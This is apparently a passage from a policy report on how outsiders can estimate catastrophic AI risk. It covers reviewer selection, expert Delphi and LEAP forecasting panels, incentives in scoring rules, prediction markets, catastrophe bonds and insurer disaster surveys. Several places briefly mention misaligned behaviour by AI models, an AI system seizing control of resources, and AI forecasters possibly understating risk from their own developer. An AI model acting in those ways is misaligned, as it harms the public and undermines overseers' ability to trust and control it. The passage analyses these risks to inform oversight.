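If developers don't choose the reviewer, someone else has to, and they may also have a preferred answer. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might appoint lenient reviewers, and one in a dispute with a particular company might appoint harsh ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could sit outside government, partly to protect it from political changes and limits on public salaries. But it would still need a legislature to give it the legal powers to collect fees and compel access, and the legislature could later revoke them.

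Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that evaluators and developers' employees often share social circles and ideas about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Having the fund choose reviewers at random doesn't correct a bias that all the qualified candidates share, such as believing a risk is twice or half as high as it really is.

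Some of the proposed safeguards would limit the effect of such opinions. A reviewer who has to record a plan before testing can't quietly drop tests with unwelcome results. Hidden test cases could include systems without faults as well as faulty ones, to catch reviewers who raise false alarms and those who miss real faults.

Having an oversight body appoint the reviewer wouldn't settle the disagreements about how to model AI risk that Jackson and colleagues described. If the body appointed only one reviewer, it would be choosing a method, and perhaps the answer, without realising it. It could instead appoint two reviewers who use different methods, keep them from seeing each other's figures until both had finished, and publish both sets. This would nearly double the cost, and the field is already short of people, so it would make sense to do this only for ratings that a release depends on.

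## Forecasting panels, markets and payment for accuracy

Asking a few hundred outsiders for a probability estimate costs much less than commissioning two expert reviews of every important rating, and organisers can pay the outsiders for being right. Most of them have no AI product to sell, but they know less about the models than the developers do.

### The study of 272 experts

Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

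The study divided AI risk into 24 kinds, from toxic content to weapons. The experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that might occur within five years, for each kind of risk they knew about. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Under "business as usual", with no new precautions, the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%. With practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

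The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) publicly reported that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. That follows from the averages, but the study did not collect estimates of the overall chance. For 18 risks with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% if they always occur together and 85% if they are independent.

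The threshold also covers very different events. Anthropic cited an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 160 times the study's $100 billion threshold. The losses also don't have to come from one event. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the harm from discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the harm would reach $100 billion in five years without anything most people would call a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

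Only nine respondents worked for a leading AI company, and 102 worked at universities. The paper reports the answers only in aggregate, so it doesn't show whether people in the industry saw less risk than others. Nine people, each rating only some of the risks, would be too few to establish that anyway.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

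For one question, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

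Another question concerned an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

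*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when the question set no condition on progress. The institute's summary of the wave compares the three groups, but it does not compare experts inside the industry with those outside it.

### Matching a panel's figures to a risk report

The panels and the developers are estimating different things:

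| Estimate | Event | Cause | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% for each of 18 risks (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the equivalent | Any AI, with no new precautions | Five years, to late 2030 |
| 62% (LEAP experts) | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Any AI | To the end of 2050 |
| 0.3% (LEAP experts) | Death of more than 10% of humanity | Any AI | By 2030 |
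| "Low" (Anthropic, August 2026) | Catastrophic harm | Misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's own models, after safeguards | Models as of July 15, 2026 |

Most of the gap between Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3% probably comes from the difference in events, since a $100 billion loss is far more likely than 800 million deaths. The two studies also combine answers differently, with Saeri and colleagues reporting averages and LEAP reporting medians. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 10.8% and the median is 2%.

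Even forecasters sometimes treat different events as the same one. In its announcement, the institute contrasts the experts' estimates of 0.3% and 2% with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction, although he spoke only of things going "really, really badly".

The difference between a developer's rating and a panel's figure therefore doesn't measure shading. A 10% risk from all AI over five years is about 2.1% a year. If one developer's models account for a fifth of that, and a quarter of the developer's share comes from misaligned behaviour rather than misuse, the figure to compare with the developer's rating is about 0.1% a year. The developer could call that "low" and still agree with the panel. But both fractions are guesses, and other guesses could give 0.01% or 1%.

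A panel could avoid the conversion by answering the developer's own question. For example, it could estimate the chance that misaligned behaviour by the models in Anthropic's August report will cause at least $100 billion of damage within a year. Anthropic would also have to give a number.

### What panellists know and who they are

Panellists mostly have to rely on public information. The experts who answered in late 2025 couldn't have known that Anthropic's weapons filters weren't running on its contractors' platforms, because the company disclosed this only in August 2026.

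The choice of panellists also affects the answer. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those invitees completed the survey. Others nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such volunteers may worry more than the average expert. Experts rated only risks in their own specialties, and someone who chose to study bioweapons probably fears them more than most people do.

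Some panellists may have had stakes of their own. Many of the paper's co-authors took part as experts, and the co-authors include Trout of the insurance firm AIUC, employees of companies that sell AI governance tools, and two employees of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study. The bank reviewed the design but had no influence over the data or the analysis, and the five core researchers declared no competing interests. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could win customers or attention with an individual figure, but a high average could still help everyone who works on AI risk.

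### Outsiders who underestimated AI

Forecasters with nothing to gain can still be badly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were generally the only group to overestimate it, and they did so slightly.

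So the people with the clearest stake in predicting fast progress made the most accurate forecasts. They may have known about unreleased models, or the forecast that was good for sales may have happened to be right. Lowering their forecasts to correct for that stake would have made them less accurate.

The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Todd, who sits on the panel, gave it 7% by the end of 2027.

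Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to score below 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* came closer. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, they were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

Todd's examples are also less independent than they look, because a single unexpected acceleration in AI progress would lead to results above forecast on many tests at once. Superforecasters have since changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years sooner than experts expected.

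By LEAP's figures, forecasters who underestimate the chance of rapid progress would also underestimate the risk of a catastrophe, even if they were right about how dangerous slow and rapid progress would each be. If those were the only two possibilities, the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 0.26% with a 20% chance of rapid progress and 0.63% with a 60% chance.

### Why accuracy pays so little for rare events

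A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but it may still give forecasters little reason to care whether a small probability is 1% or 0.1%.

If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% and a forecaster who knows this states 0.1%, the expected Brier penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. If the forecaster's pay falls by $10,000 times the penalty, understating the risk tenfold costs an average of 81 cents. A forecaster who also gained $1.80 for each percentage point taken off the estimate would expect to earn the most by stating 0.1%.

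The logarithmic score treats this error as more serious. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The expected penalty rises by

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0230 − 0.0090 = 0.014.

The two scores use different scales, so it helps to compare each with a more ordinary mistake:

| Score | Stating 50% when the chance is 60% | Stating 0.1% when the chance is 1% |
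|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.000081 |
| Logarithmic | 0.020 | 0.014 |

The penalty for the tenfold understatement is less than a hundredth of the penalty for the ordinary mistake under the Brier score, but about 70% of it under the logarithmic score.

But the logarithmic score punishes the understatement only if the catastrophe happens. At $10,000 a point, these are the penalties:

| Outcome | Forecaster who states 1% | Forecaster who states 0.1% |
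|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | $101 | $10 |
| Catastrophe | $46,052 | $69,078 |

A forecaster with only $20,000 to lose would lose all of it in a catastrophe, whether they had stated 1% or 0.1%. Stating 0.1% therefore costs them less if nothing happens and no more if a catastrophe occurs. The nearly insolvent insurer had the same reason to undercharge. The organisers would also need centuries without a catastrophe to distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% one.

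One way to avoid the wait is reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute used it for long-run questions with 169 forecasters. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about the evidence others will find convincing, but it also rewards a shared mistake. Someone who believes a risk is 5% but expects everyone else to say 0.5% earns more by predicting 0.5%.

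Readers can misunderstand the results too. LEAP once asked its panellists to predict what the panel would say in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* initially presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected this after readers objected.

### Markets on catastrophe

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it.

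Betting markets work well for ordinary events. *Agreeing to Disagree* examined over 200,000 soccer matches on Betfair, an exchange where bettors trade with each other, and found that odds before kick-off were accurate on average. But people who accepted someone else's offer lost more heavily on longshots, and late in matches even the people who had made the offers lost money on them. Market odds may therefore be less reliable for catastrophes, which are extreme longshots.

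Traders who correctly bet on a disaster may be unable to collect their winnings. If traders believe that a disaster has a 2% chance, but that only one such disaster in ten would leave the exchange able to pay, a contract that promises $1 is worth 0.2 cents to them. Someone who reads that price as a probability would put the risk at 0.2%. A contract on human extinction is worth nothing to traders, however likely they think extinction is.

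Prices can also stay too high. If a contract on a catastrophe by 2050 costs 10 cents but the true chance is 2%, someone who bets against it puts up 90 cents and gets $1 back after 24 years, a return of less than half a percent a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, a savings account would do better, so nobody has much reason to correct the price.

Traders can predict an event correctly and still lose because of a contract's wording. LEAP asked when American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets cover few questions and that people exploit the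 small print.

Traders may have stakes outside the market. A developer could expect to gain by betting $50,000 to push the price of a catastrophe contract from 5 cents to 2 cents if it thought the lower price would save it $1 million in insurance or regulatory costs. The low price would give other traders a reason to buy, but only if they expected to be paid.

The market's operator has a stake too, because it charges a fee on trades and so gains from questions that attract a lot of betting. It also chooses which questions to list and how to word them. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that prediction markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry this year, with the President's son as an adviser. Political ties could influence which questions an operator lists, even if they don't affect the prices.

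AI forecasters may soon make panels and markets less necessary. Alexander reports that the best ones now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. A model can answer a developer's exact question within minutes. But nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual questions, and the models come from developers with a stake in the answer. A useful check would be whether each model estimates a lower risk for its own developer than other models do.

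### Catastrophe bonds

Bonds can make payments depend on events that are bad enough to matter but mild enough that investors can still be paid. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a high annual rate. If a disaster meets the bond's terms, the money goes towards covering the damage and the investors lose it.

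Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose similar bonds for AI, with developers paying the investors. The money is set aside from the start, so the investors can't go bankrupt and leave the claim unpaid. The developer wants a low rate and the investors want a high one, so neither can set the rate alone.

Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year. The developer would pay that 2% plus another four to six times that amount, for a total of 10 to 14%. To estimate the expected loss, a reader has to work backwards from the total. In past bonds, the extra payment was roughly two to five times the expected loss, so a total of 12% would suggest an expected loss of 2 to 4%. That range is wide, but it is much more precise than calling the risk "low". The estimate may be too high, because an AI disaster would probably also hurt technology shares,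 and investors would charge more for a loss that came when their other investments were falling.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.5% of the $100 billion in the expert study. Reti and Weil think the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even then, the price would reflect the chance that losses reach the bonds' limit, not how far they might exceed it.

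The harder problem is deciding when the bonds pay. Court judgments are accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, can be confirmed sooner but may not match the harm people care about. Basing payment on total industry losses avoids arguments about whose model was at fault, but then careful developers partly pay for careless ones. A reader commenting on the article objected that after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts, measurements or industry left.

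Reti and Weil would also adjust each developer's rate according to a safety index built on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. This would give developers a new reason to want lenient evaluators, just as bond issuers wanted lenient credit rating agencies. If each developer has $100 million of cover, one percentage point on the rate comes to $1 million a year. That might influence which evaluator a developer favours, but it would hardly change how a company with billions in revenue builds its models.

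If investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. Their refusal could also mean they didn't understand the product. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and could gain from a market that needs such measurements.

### A yearly disaster scenario for insurers

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an annual government survey of insurers about AI disasters, based on one the US Treasury runs for its terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest relevant insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond.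 The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

Because insurers have to assume that the attack happens, the survey estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is. A panel could estimate the probability. If insurers put the cost of an AI scenario at $50 billion and a panel gave it a 0.2% chance per year, the expected loss would be $100 million a year.

Insurers are well placed to estimate the cost because they know what their own policies cover. They would also have to decide whether the many policies that don't mention AI would pay, which could reveal how much silent cover they have sold.

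Insurers that want the government to share AI losses, as it does for terrorism, would gain from a high total. But the Treasury receives only combined, anonymous results, so an insurer that exaggerated would barely change the total and would get no credit for it. The programme also checks its estimates against figures from state regulators.

Carpenter and colleagues recognise that an AI disaster might be global or set off further disasters, which would make its cost much harder to estimate than that of a plane crash at a known location. The survey would also miss uninsured damage.

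The government could get closer to a probability by asking what each insurer would charge to cover its share of the scenario. The prices would include loading, but if they doubled in a year for the same scenario, that would suggest insurers thought the risk had risen or become harder to judge. The survey could also include smaller scenarios, such as a two-day failure at a major AI supplier. Some of these would probably happen within a few years, and the government could then compare the insurers' estimates with the claims they paid.
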